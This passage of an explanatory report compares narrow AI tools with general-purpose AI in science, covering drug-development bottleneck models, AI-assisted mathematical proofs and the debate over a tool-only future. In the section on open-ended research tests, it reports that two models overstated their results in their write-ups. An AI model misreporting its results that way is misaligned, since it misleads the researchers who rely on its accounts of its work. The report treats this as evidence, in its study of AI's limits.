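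Mohnen and Gans did not measure $\tau$ or test whether later tools perform worse. The loss may be small, because the structures that became more common are also valuable training data for tools that still handle changes of shape and unfamiliar drug complexes poorly. The loss is also less worrying if Sun and colleagues are right that the study of novel proteins stopped declining.

Public funders could pay for the experiments that laboratories neglect. The US Protein Structure Initiative did this from 2000 to 2017, choosing proteins from large families that had no known structure. Fewer than 3 per cent of the selected proteins led to a deposited structure, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Better predictions might now make such a programme cheaper because they help turn X-ray data into structures, but laboratories would still have to produce and crystallise the proteins.

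### AI use across the sciences

AlphaFold2 is a single tool in one field. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers used AI. According to Physics World, the papers were published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. On papers that experts had labelled, the model had an F1 score of 0.875. This score is a kind of average of the share of papers it picked that really used AI and the share of all the AI papers that it found.

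The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

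The gap in output doesn't measure the effect of AI, because these scientists too chose whether to use it. A gap can also arise simply because scientists who publish more have more chances to produce an AI paper. If every paper had a 5 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with two papers would have a 10 per cent chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 20 papers a 64 per cent chance. Scientists with an AI paper would then have published more on average, even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

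The AlphaFold2 studies suggest that such a gap might shrink a great deal in a more careful comparison. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who matched researchers on their earlier careers, found that those who built on the tool published only 2.5 per cent more papers. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since other kinds of AI may help more with writing papers, but a threefold effect looks very unlikely.

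There are similar doubts about whether AI caused the narrowing of topics. Machine learning needs data, so scientists first use it on subjects with large datasets. Papers that use AI would then cover fewer topics even if AI had not led anyone to change subject. The project's page, the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, says that AI adoption "is associated with" the contraction, which is more cautious than the university's news article.

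Sun and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this narrowing with their own results. They let $z$ stand for how far a project is from existing knowledge, and $h(z)$ for its chance of success. A tool's information gain is then

$$r(z) = \frac{h_{\text{with tool}}(z)}{h_{\text{without tool}}(z)}$$

A tool that raises the chance of success from 60 to 66 per cent on familiar projects and from 10 to 20 per cent on remote ones makes remote projects relatively more attractive, because it doubles their chance of success but multiplies that of familiar projects by only 1.1. A tool that works only where data are plentiful has the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold2 is the first type, because it gives useful predictions even for many proteins without close relatives whose structures have been solved. Traditional molecular replacement is the second type, since it needs a similar structure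 to start from. By this account, whether narrow tools broaden research or narrow it depends on how well they work far from their training data, where developers also find them hardest to test.

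## Models of bottlenecks: why a faster step does not always speed up the whole

AlphaFold2 changed how laboratories solve protein structures, but nobody has yet found that it clearly increased early drug testing. Simple models of research as a chain of steps help explain why a much better tool can have only a small effect on the final result.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a tool affects a share $s$ of the time a project takes and makes that part $k$ times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

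$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole system.

Bringing a drug from the laboratory to the US market takes 10 to 12 years on average, according to *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the usual time from finding a target to having an optimised molecule at four to five years. For a drug that takes 12 years, 4.5 of them before human trials, $s$ is 0.375. If AI makes the early work ten times faster, the speed-up is

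$$\frac{1}{0.625+0.0375}\approx 1.5$$

and the drug arrives after about 8 years. Even if the early work took no time at all, the remaining steps would still take 7.5 years. Halving the time those later steps take would save 3.75 years, almost as much as the 4 years saved by making the early work ten times faster.

The later steps may now take even longer. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for clinical development alone in 2025. With 4.5 years of earlier work added, making that earlier work ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

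The formula describes the time a single drug takes. Faster early work also lets companies start more projects, but these lead to more medicines only if there are enough patients, trial sites and money to test them.

### Fewer failures

AI could also help by making fewer drugs fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that, between 2014 and 2023, 47 per cent of drugs passed phase 1, 28 per cent of those passed phase 2, and 55 per cent of those passed phase 3. Regulators then approved 92 per cent of the drugs that companies submitted. A drug entering phase 1 therefore had a chance of approval of

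$$0.47 \times 0.28 \times 0.55 \times 0.92 \approx 0.067$$

or about 1 in 15. Because the rates multiply, a proportional improvement in any phase has the same effect on the final odds. Raising the phase 1 rate to 75 per cent, the rate IQVIA found for AI-assisted drugs, has about the same effect as raising the phase 2 rate to 45 per cent.

The two improvements differ in what they save. Santoro (2026) puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in phase 1, $13 million in phase 2, and $20 million or often far more in phase 3. Using the lowest figure for phase 3, and counting the failures, the trials cost:

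| Success rates | Chance of approval | Trial costs per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 6.7% | $191 million |
| Phase 1 raised to 75% | 10.6% | $169 million |
| Phase 2 raised to 45% | 10.7% | $134 million |

A better phase 1 success rate saves less than a better phase 2 rate, because the company must then pay for more phase 2 trials, most of which still fail. It also can't raise the chance of approval as much. That chance would be 14 per cent if every drug passed phase 1, but 24 per cent if every drug passed phase 2.

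A high phase 1 success rate isn't always a good sign. Norstella reports that the rate fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to below 40 per cent, partly because companies now look for signs of a biological effect early and drop drugs that don't show one. Some of those drugs would otherwise have failed later, at greater cost.

Passing phase 2 depends largely on whether earlier tests predict what happens in patients. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* defines a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its results and the drug candidates' usefulness in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that a small fall in predictive validity can cancel out a large gain in the number of candidates tested.

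Suppose a laboratory picks the candidate with the best test score, and both scores and usefulness follow a bell curve. The top score among 100 candidates is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and among 10,000 it is 3.9 above. The expected usefulness of the pick is this lead multiplied by the correlation between score and usefulness. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among 100 is expected to be 1.25 standard deviations more useful than average. With a correlation of 0.33, the laboratory would need 10,000 candidates to do as well. AI can supply the extra candidates cheaply, but improving the test enough to raise the correlation from 0.33 to 0.5 would achieve the same result with only 100.

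### Jones's model of AI in research

The speed-up formula assumes that a project cannot move money or staff from one step to another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) drops that assumption. In its economic model, progress depends on many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how much better or cheaper it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

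The main examples combine the tasks by a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. As Jones (2026) explains in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, the harmonic mean of one and infinity is only two. Let $s$ now be the share of research spending that goes on tasks machines do, and $\lambda$ the factor by which the machines improve. Progress then speeds up by

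$$\frac{1}{\left(1-s+\frac{s}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\right)^2}$$

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at all the tasks this third pays for, progress in Jones's model would be 2.25 times as fast. The plain formula gives only 1.5. Jones's model gives more because researchers also move the money they no longer need for the automated tasks to the other tasks. Those tasks then get 1.5 times the resources, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

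Much of that third pays for microscopes, buildings and materials, which AI cannot replace. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, the limit would be 1.44 times. Even that gain would matter a great deal over time. Jones calculates that raising economic growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, a similar proportional gain, would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years, rather than about 15 times.

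AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks that people do now. If machines were infinitely good at everything they did, progress would be 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 times as fast if they took over half, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 per cent. In this model, the number of tasks machines do soon matters more than how well they do a few of them.

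The evidence for the harmonic mean is indirect. Jones relies on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found bottlenecks in all of the hundreds of fields it covered, typically close in strength to the harmonic case. But that study compared people in research teams, not machines. The model may also be too optimistic about clinical trials, because extra money can help recruit patients faster but cannot shorten a year of follow-up. The plain formula is probably more accurate for that part of the work.

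Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, presents a different model that multiplies productivity at four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. Because the stages are multiplied, a tenfold gain at any one of them raises the result tenfold, however slow the others are. Multiplication suits success rates better than time, which adds up across stages. Even so, Oettl thinks AI has moved the bottleneck in drug discovery from design to testing.

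### Objections to the models

All these models assume a fixed list of steps, but good predictions could shorten or eliminate some later steps, as AlphaFold's predictions already do in crystallography. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that better drugs could likewise cut clinical trials to about a year.

Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. The main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. An unusually good rat model predicts which drugs will work, and 84 per cent of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures. Because fractures are rare, a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, takes three to five years, and costs $500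 million to $1 billion.

The osteoporosis case is good evidence that a high chance of success does not by itself make trials cheap. But Amodei's argument is partly right, because a more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. The trial of the hypothetical blood pressure drug M, which cut the share of patients who had a stroke from 4 to 3 per cent, needed about 5,300 patients per group. If the drug cut the share to 2 per cent, about 1,100 per group would be enough. Recruitment would be much quicker, although doctors would still have to wait for strokes to occur.

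A reliable surrogate outcome could shorten that wait. Bone density is the obvious candidate for osteoporosis, but Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify it for use in trials. The obstacles were scattered data, little funding and a slow, opaque approval process, not a lack of scientific ability. Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Regulators usually accept quick surrogates for blood cancers, but do so only about half the time for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money than solid tumours.

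People can also reorganise work around a new tool. Oettl gives the example of the electric motor. Early factories had several storeys, with belts running from a central steam-driven shaft. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a motor gained little. The large gains came 30 to 40 years later, when owners moved to single-storey factories and gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Existing AI tools may therefore eventually deliver more than they have so far. But reorganisation does not always need AI. In the English lung cancer trial, same-day reporting and CT scans halved the time to diagnosis.

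### The fields compared

The models explain much of the difference between the fields:

| Field | Step that got faster | Step that now limits progress | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Predicting the shape of a single protein | Learning what a protein does in disease; predicting RNA and antibody complexes | Biological; lack of data |
| Weather forecasting | Computing the forecast | Measuring the atmosphere; acting on warnings | Physical; institutional |
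| Mathematics and algorithms | Finding constructions | Problems without an automatic score | Closest to a lack of data |
| Materials | Proposing stable crystals | Making them and proving them useful | Physical; lack of data on failures |
| Drugs | Finding and improving molecules | Choosing the right target; trials in patients | Biological; institutional |
| Medical imaging | Reading scans | Follow-up care; measuring patient outcomes | Institutional; biological |

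Progress stalled least in weather forecasting and mathematics, where checking an answer is quick and inexpensive. ECMWF produces four forecasts a day, so it can check more than 4,000 in the three years that rentosertib's phase 3 trial should take. Frequent checks help developers see what to fix and help users judge how far to trust a tool. Oettl gives a similar reason for AI's rapid progress in software, where testing is also digital.

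Quick tests are not enough if they measure the wrong thing. Progress stalled most in drugs and materials because the quick tests in those fields, such as whether a protein binds or a crystal forms, leave out much of what makes a candidate useful.

### What more intelligence could relieve

More capable AI could clearly help with the steps that are mostly reasoning. It might plan better syntheses, interpret ambiguous X-ray data, or find a surrogate outcome in old trial records. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) suggest that AI could also make testing more efficient by finding suitable participants, analysing results and running laboratory robots. Narrow tools could do much of this. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, which depend heavily on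 experiments.

It is less clear whether intelligence can make up for missing data. Santoro considers this an open question for the causes of disease, which scientists understand only in fragments. A much better reasoner might get more out of those fragments, or they might not contain the necessary information. Teslo leans towards the second view, because most AI systems for drug development are trained on data from cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. Better models would need more data from early human trials, so progress would depend on how fast those trials run.

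The time it takes for effects to appear in patients also limits how quickly trials can finish. Some side effects appear only after months, and many chronic diseases take years to get worse. Unlike baricitinib's COVID-19 trials, a trial of a drug against ageing would take decades, unless researchers first found an early measure that reliably predicts how long people stay healthy. Jones adds that people depend on many organs, so greatly extending healthy life would take progress against many diseases at once.

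Other delays come from rules and organisation. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified, while in the United States the FDA must usually review them too. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast, which is weak evidence for the size of the gain. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that enrolling patients took a median of more than 16 months in 2025. If a drug needed three trials in a row, each with 16 months of enrolment, halving the enrolment time in all three would save two years.

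## Comparison with general-purpose AI: what it has added in science

Estimating what a tool-only future would give up requires knowing how much further general-purpose systems get than narrow tools on the same problems. The difference is clearest in mathematics, where general-purpose models produced a series of major results in 2026.

### From First Proof to the October release

In February 2026, leading mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. Each problem required a complete argument in a specialised field, which usually takes an expert to judge, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI tried all ten with an unreleased model, and researchers sometimes prompted it to refine its reasoning. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the proofs were probably correct, but that one the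 company had been confident about was wrong.

Progress was fast after that. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the language model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, roughly the claim that certain polynomial formulas can always be reversed by other polynomial formulas. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a colleague had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the result.

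In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or substantial progress on ten old problems. The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) points out that it did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. If it had failed on 90 others at the same price, the model would have succeeded on one problem in ten, and each success would have cost under $20,000, which is still cheap for research.

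In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company stated its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on a rival solution, announced a stronger one in November.

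OpenAI then released hundreds of results at once on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model, and Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI withdrew three of the released papers, all in algebraic geometry, after someone found a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof.

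### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Researchers have used both narrow tools and general-purpose models to work on matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve's method for 4-by-4 matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, and theorists had reached about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's collection contained a method with an exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and one with exactly 2.25 on 2 October, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Several outside researchers have since proved the same upper limit in their own ways. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) is one of the fullest explanations.

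On 24 November, OpenAI added a proof that no faster method exists. The proof is by contradiction. If there were a faster method, one could use it to shrink certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than another theorem allows. The Lean version covers methods that use addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not division. An older theorem of Strassen's shows that allowing division doesn't change the exponent for most number systems, including the real and complex numbers.

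AlphaEvolve, which only finds constructions, could not have produced this second half. The theorem says very little about small matrices, however. It implies that multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes at least

$$\frac{n^{9/4}}{2}$$

multiplications or divisions. For 4-by-4 matrices this is 11.3, so at least 12, while AlphaEvolve's method uses 48. The general theorem therefore leaves AlphaEvolve's question, how few multiplications are enough at this size, almost untouched. Maier does not expect it to change practical computing either, because it describes how the work grows for very large matrices.

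OpenAI has published little about how people guided this work. If the upper limit was typical of the collection, it took one prompt.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and says that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the primes cannot stray far from their expected number. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ the standard estimate of it. The hypothesis then implies, for all $x$ from 2,657 upwards, that

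$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent.

Claude's first serious attempt to prove the hypothesis, in August 2026, failed but led to a theorem about the share of zeros that lie on the line. People at Anthropic asked for the proof and then did little more than encourage it. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated much of the checking to 60 copies of itself, Scientific American reports. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes how one copy worked for three and a half hours on an idea from the coordinating Claude. The idea led nowhere, but the copy found another use for the same mathematical object, which resulted in the theorem. Anthropic describes the theorem as an unintended by-product,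 and the mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from it to a proof of the hypothesis.

Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a full proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. They started from an existing method for a similar hypothesis about curves. That method relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of how to imitate it.

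The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge chose not to publish a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and proves exactly the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

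Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This limits how much other mathematicians have gained so far. Thousands of papers already assumed the hypothesis was true, so the proof makes their results certain but does not change them. The larger benefit would come from new ideas that work on other problems, and extracting them from the proof could take years.

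### How much people steered

| Result in 2026 | What people contributed | How others checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture disproved | Suggesting the problem; working with the model | Several mathematicians |
| Theorem about the zeta function's zeros | The original request; encouragement | Two Anthropic mathematicians; Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem formalised | A one-line goal; comments on priorities | Lean |
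| Matrix exponent of 9/4 | Little published detail | New proofs of the upper limit; Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks of work by a number theorist | Lean; several independent checkers |

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's task was to turn the known mathematics into a proof a computer could check. A group led from Imperial College had been working on this since 2024. Anthropic reports that Claude finished in 11 days, and that people wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the goal.

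The Riemann proof needed much more human help than most of the others. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* singles it out among recent AI results because it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The failed attempt in August fits this view, but the comparison is imperfect because Alpöge could also build on whatever people and models had learned since then.

AlphaEvolve improves constructions against an evaluator that a person has written, while general-purpose models prove theorems, invent definitions and choose their own next steps. Nobody seems to have run both on the same problems with the same budget, so there is no fair measure of the gap on the constructions that suit AlphaEvolve. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is such a construction. A computer can verify it with routine algebra, so a search tool might in principle have found it, although it is not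 obvious how to score a near miss.

It is harder to say whether a narrow system built only to write proofs could have achieved the rest. Lean can check such a system's work as strictly as it checks Claude's. Lean's timeline records that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus autonomously solved nine of Erdős's problems in May 2026, but these are much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, the chess computer that won by searching further ahead than any person could. Deep Blue was a narrow tool, so if Zador is right, breadth outside mathematics may have mattered less than the amount of searching. However, Zador is not a mathematician and based the analysis on an automatic classification of the proof's steps. The Riemann proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and so far only general-purpose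 models have combined so much.

People might also have proved some of these theorems later without AI. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, another mathematician released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Terence Tao had recently guessed that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis around 2050. If that was a fair guess, general-purpose AI brought the proof forward by more than 20 years compared with a future that had only narrow tools.

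### Agents in the laboratory

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. Williams is less sure that this ability carries over to work outside mathematics and coding. So far, there is much less evidence of general-purpose AI contributing to laboratory science than to mathematics.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks those that remain. Scientists tested a few of the proposals in the laboratory. Some existing drugs that the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited leukaemia cells. Tests in small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue also supported some of its suggested targets for liver scarring.

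In a third case, which resembled a blind test, a team at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published the answer. The AI co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the same as the team's explanation, that the pieces of DNA pick up tails from different viruses. However, New Scientist reported that the team had given the system the team's own 2023 paper. That paper was a large hint because it already described how this DNA uses the tails of viruses.

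Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, covers more of the research process. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its agents read the literature and proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. They chose drugs to test, analysed the results and planned the next round, while people did the physical experiments. Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, another eye disease. It made the cells take up more debris, and a follow-up experiment pointed to a possible reason.

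Neither study tested its candidates in patients, so neither shows that anyone has benefited. The candidates have passed a first validation in cells or tissue, but so had Recursion's REC-994 before it disappointed in patients. Baricitinib, which BenevolentAI's knowledge graph proposed for COVID-19, got much further in testing. A narrow tool therefore has the strongest case for having found a new use for an old drug. However, the agents' proposals are only a year or two old, and a chronic eye disease takes far longer to study than COVID-19 did.

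### Tests of open-ended research

Individual successes don't show how often agents fail. Two studies in 2026 tested agents on research into AI itself, which should suit them because the experiments run entirely on computers.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

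In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though the study shows that an agent can write and run all the code for a project and still draw conclusions that an expert would not accept.

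Some of the same models were involved in both these failures and the proofs. Claude Fable 5 helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture and then achieved almost nothing on Epoch AI's task. This is probably because a proof can be checked exactly, so a model can discard its own mistakes. In open-ended research, somebody has to judge whether an experiment answers the question, and a model that overrates its own results will build on bad ones. Search tools also depend on a reliable score, and general-purpose AI seems to have reduced that dependence without removing it.

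### Overtaken, complemented or equally stuck

General-purpose models have clearly overtaken narrow tools at proving theorems. The two are harder to separate for constructions, because AlphaEvolve gets its proposals from Gemini. The bottleneck in mathematics is also moving from finding proofs to understanding them. McBurnett quotes Tao's proposal that mathematicians put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on explaining and refereeing proofs.

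In protein structure and drug design, agents mostly complement narrow tools by using them. They still depend on the same structure databases and on repeated laboratory tests, as the agents that designed aptamers did. An agent can choose a target, run a design program and read the results without waiting for a chemist, but it saves little time on clinical trials, which also delay drugs designed with narrow tools alone.

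Materials science might gain more from general-purpose AI. A system that could draw on the chemical literature and check its own analysis might have caught some of A-Lab's errors. It would still have to make each crystal and test it in a device.

The leading AI weather models are narrow tools. A general agent could help engineers write the next one, but the new model would still need data from the same satellites and ground stations. In medical imaging, a broader system might read the scan, the patient's history and earlier reports together, but patients in LungIMPACT would still have faced the same queue for CT scans.

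## What supporters and critics of a tool-only future draw from the record

Supporters and critics of a tool-only future agree on many of the facts, including that AlphaFold2 solved a hard problem and that new drugs still spend years in trials. They disagree about how much general agents would add and what would be lost by waiting for them.

### Skilled people with better tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out the case for tools in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

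1. Some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that make scientific predictions or play games, are narrow.
2. The world already has skilled scientists and doctors, and good tools would make them much more productive.
3. Tools can therefore deliver almost everything people want from AI, though some cures will take longer.
4. If general AI offers something more, humanity can build it later, when it is safe, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe.

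AlphaFold2 and the AI weather models support the first point. Weather forecasting also supports the second, because forecasters already had the staff and instruments for every other step. In mathematics, people with narrow tools made much less progress and might have waited decades longer for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This fits Aguirre's claim that tools are slower, but the delay could be long.

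Some supporters go further and argue that narrow AI could provide nearly every specific benefit people imagine getting from general AI. But people must first define each tool's task, which is hard to do for a disease whose cause nobody understands.

Aguirre would also allow systems made of several components that people can monitor, even if the whole is general and capable. Any autonomous component would need a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. One way to provide a guarantee, which Aguirre credits to Max Tegmark and others, is to prove formally that a program has a certain property, such as allowing a person to shut it down. The Riemann proof shows that AI can now write enormous formal proofs, but someone must first state the property to be proved, and "under human control" is much harder to state precisely than the Riemann hypothesis.

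### The cost of waiting

Critics object that people lose a great deal by waiting. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could treat. Aguirre writes that almost everyone would still get the rewards after a delay. That is roughly true for a delay of ten years, in which 7 or 8 per cent of today's population would die, but not for a delay of 40 years.

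A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let $D$ be the delay in years, and $g$ the share of deaths that general AI would prevent but narrow tools would not. The delay then costs $D \times g \times 60$ million lives. Suppose it also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by $r$. The costs and benefits balance when

$$r = \frac{D \times g \times 60\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}}$$

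With a ten-year delay, $r$ is about 2.3 percentage points if $g$ is 30 per cent and about 0.4 percentage points if $g$ is 5 per cent.

Nobody knows the value of $g$, but the record of narrow tools provides some evidence. $g$ is smaller the more these tools achieve and the more slow trials hold back every kind of AI. The calculation favours speed by assuming that general AI would prevent these deaths from its first day and by leaving out future generations, but it also favours caution by assuming that a delay would make AI safer.

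### Whether cancer research lacks intelligence

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre and Tegmark co-founded. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her view that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does.

In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky starts from the successes of narrow tools. Software can read mammograms, predict whether a compound is toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumour. Each of these tools learned from a large collection of examples, as AlphaFold2 did from the Protein Data Bank.

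Cancer researchers have no such collection for the disease as a whole. Javorsky says the United States lacks even a shared national pool of cancer genetic data and scans. Over 90 per cent of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, and most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. Superintelligence would not remove these obstacles, so Javorsky would rather spend the money on data, specialised tools and reform.

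The point about data fits the evidence from other fields. Predictions of RNA structure are weaker where experimental structures are scarce. AI-assisted drugs have shown an advantage in phase 1 trials but not in phase 2, where success depends more on understanding the disease.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Javorsky cites estimates that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, while the number of new treatments has stayed flat. At that rate, knowledge would grow 32-fold in a year. Understanding of disease clearly doesn't grow that fast, so the estimates must measure something else, such as the volume of papers or data, which makes them weak evidence about what better reasoning could do.

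Javorsky also argues that graphics processors covering the whole Earth could not simulate a minute of a person's biology from the laws of physics. But AlphaFold2 learned to predict a protein's folded shape without simulating how it folds, and a more capable system might find similar shortcuts elsewhere.

Javorsky puts spending on the race to superintelligence at over $540 billion in 2026, 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. Investors put up most of the AI money to earn a return, so a ban on general AI would not by itself move it to cancer research.

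### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei expects far more from general AI. Tristan Harris, the Center for Humane Technology interviewer, summarises Amodei's prediction as 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The prediction rests mainly on AI acting as a researcher that chooses questions and designs experiments, instead of only analysing data that people give it.

That would be a speed-up of 10 to 20 times. To reach that speed-up in Jones's model of research, machines that were infinitely good at their tasks would have to take over about 53 to 66 per cent of what human researchers do now. This assumes the machines also take over everything that non-wage research spending pays for. If they took over only half of that, they would need to do 78 to 91 per cent of the human tasks. A large collection of narrow tools might cover as many tasks in principle, but people would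 have to build each tool and connect it to the others.

Clinical trials also limit the prediction. With enough patients, researchers could test ten unrelated treatments at once in three years. But if each treatment depends on the results of the last trial, ten three-year trials take 30 years. AI might therefore deliver a century's worth of separate discoveries in a decade, but probably not a long series of treatments that each build on how the previous one worked in patients.

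There is little direct evidence yet on AI as a biological researcher, since the studies of Robin and Google's AI co-scientist did not include tests in patients.

### Medicine as part of a whole economy

Another argument for general agents is that medicine depends on many other industries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed factories that could produce liquid helium on a large scale. Agents that could do most jobs would improve research, manufacturing and delivery together, so they should matter much more for health than a tool like AlphaFold, which improves one step of research.

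LungIMPACT illustrates the problem on a small scale, since the queue for CT scans cancelled out the time saved by faster X-ray reports. But hospitals can shorten such delays without AI by reorganising the work, and nobody has shown that general agents could expand a health service's capacity. The MRI example also involved a delay, because the economy eventually produced the helium. The economy would keep growing in a tool-only future too, though perhaps more slowly.

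The same critics say that nobody can separate the usefulness of these agents from their danger, because both come from the ability to do almost any job. Aguirre largely agrees about the danger, so he and the critics disagree about how much humanity would lose by giving such agents up.

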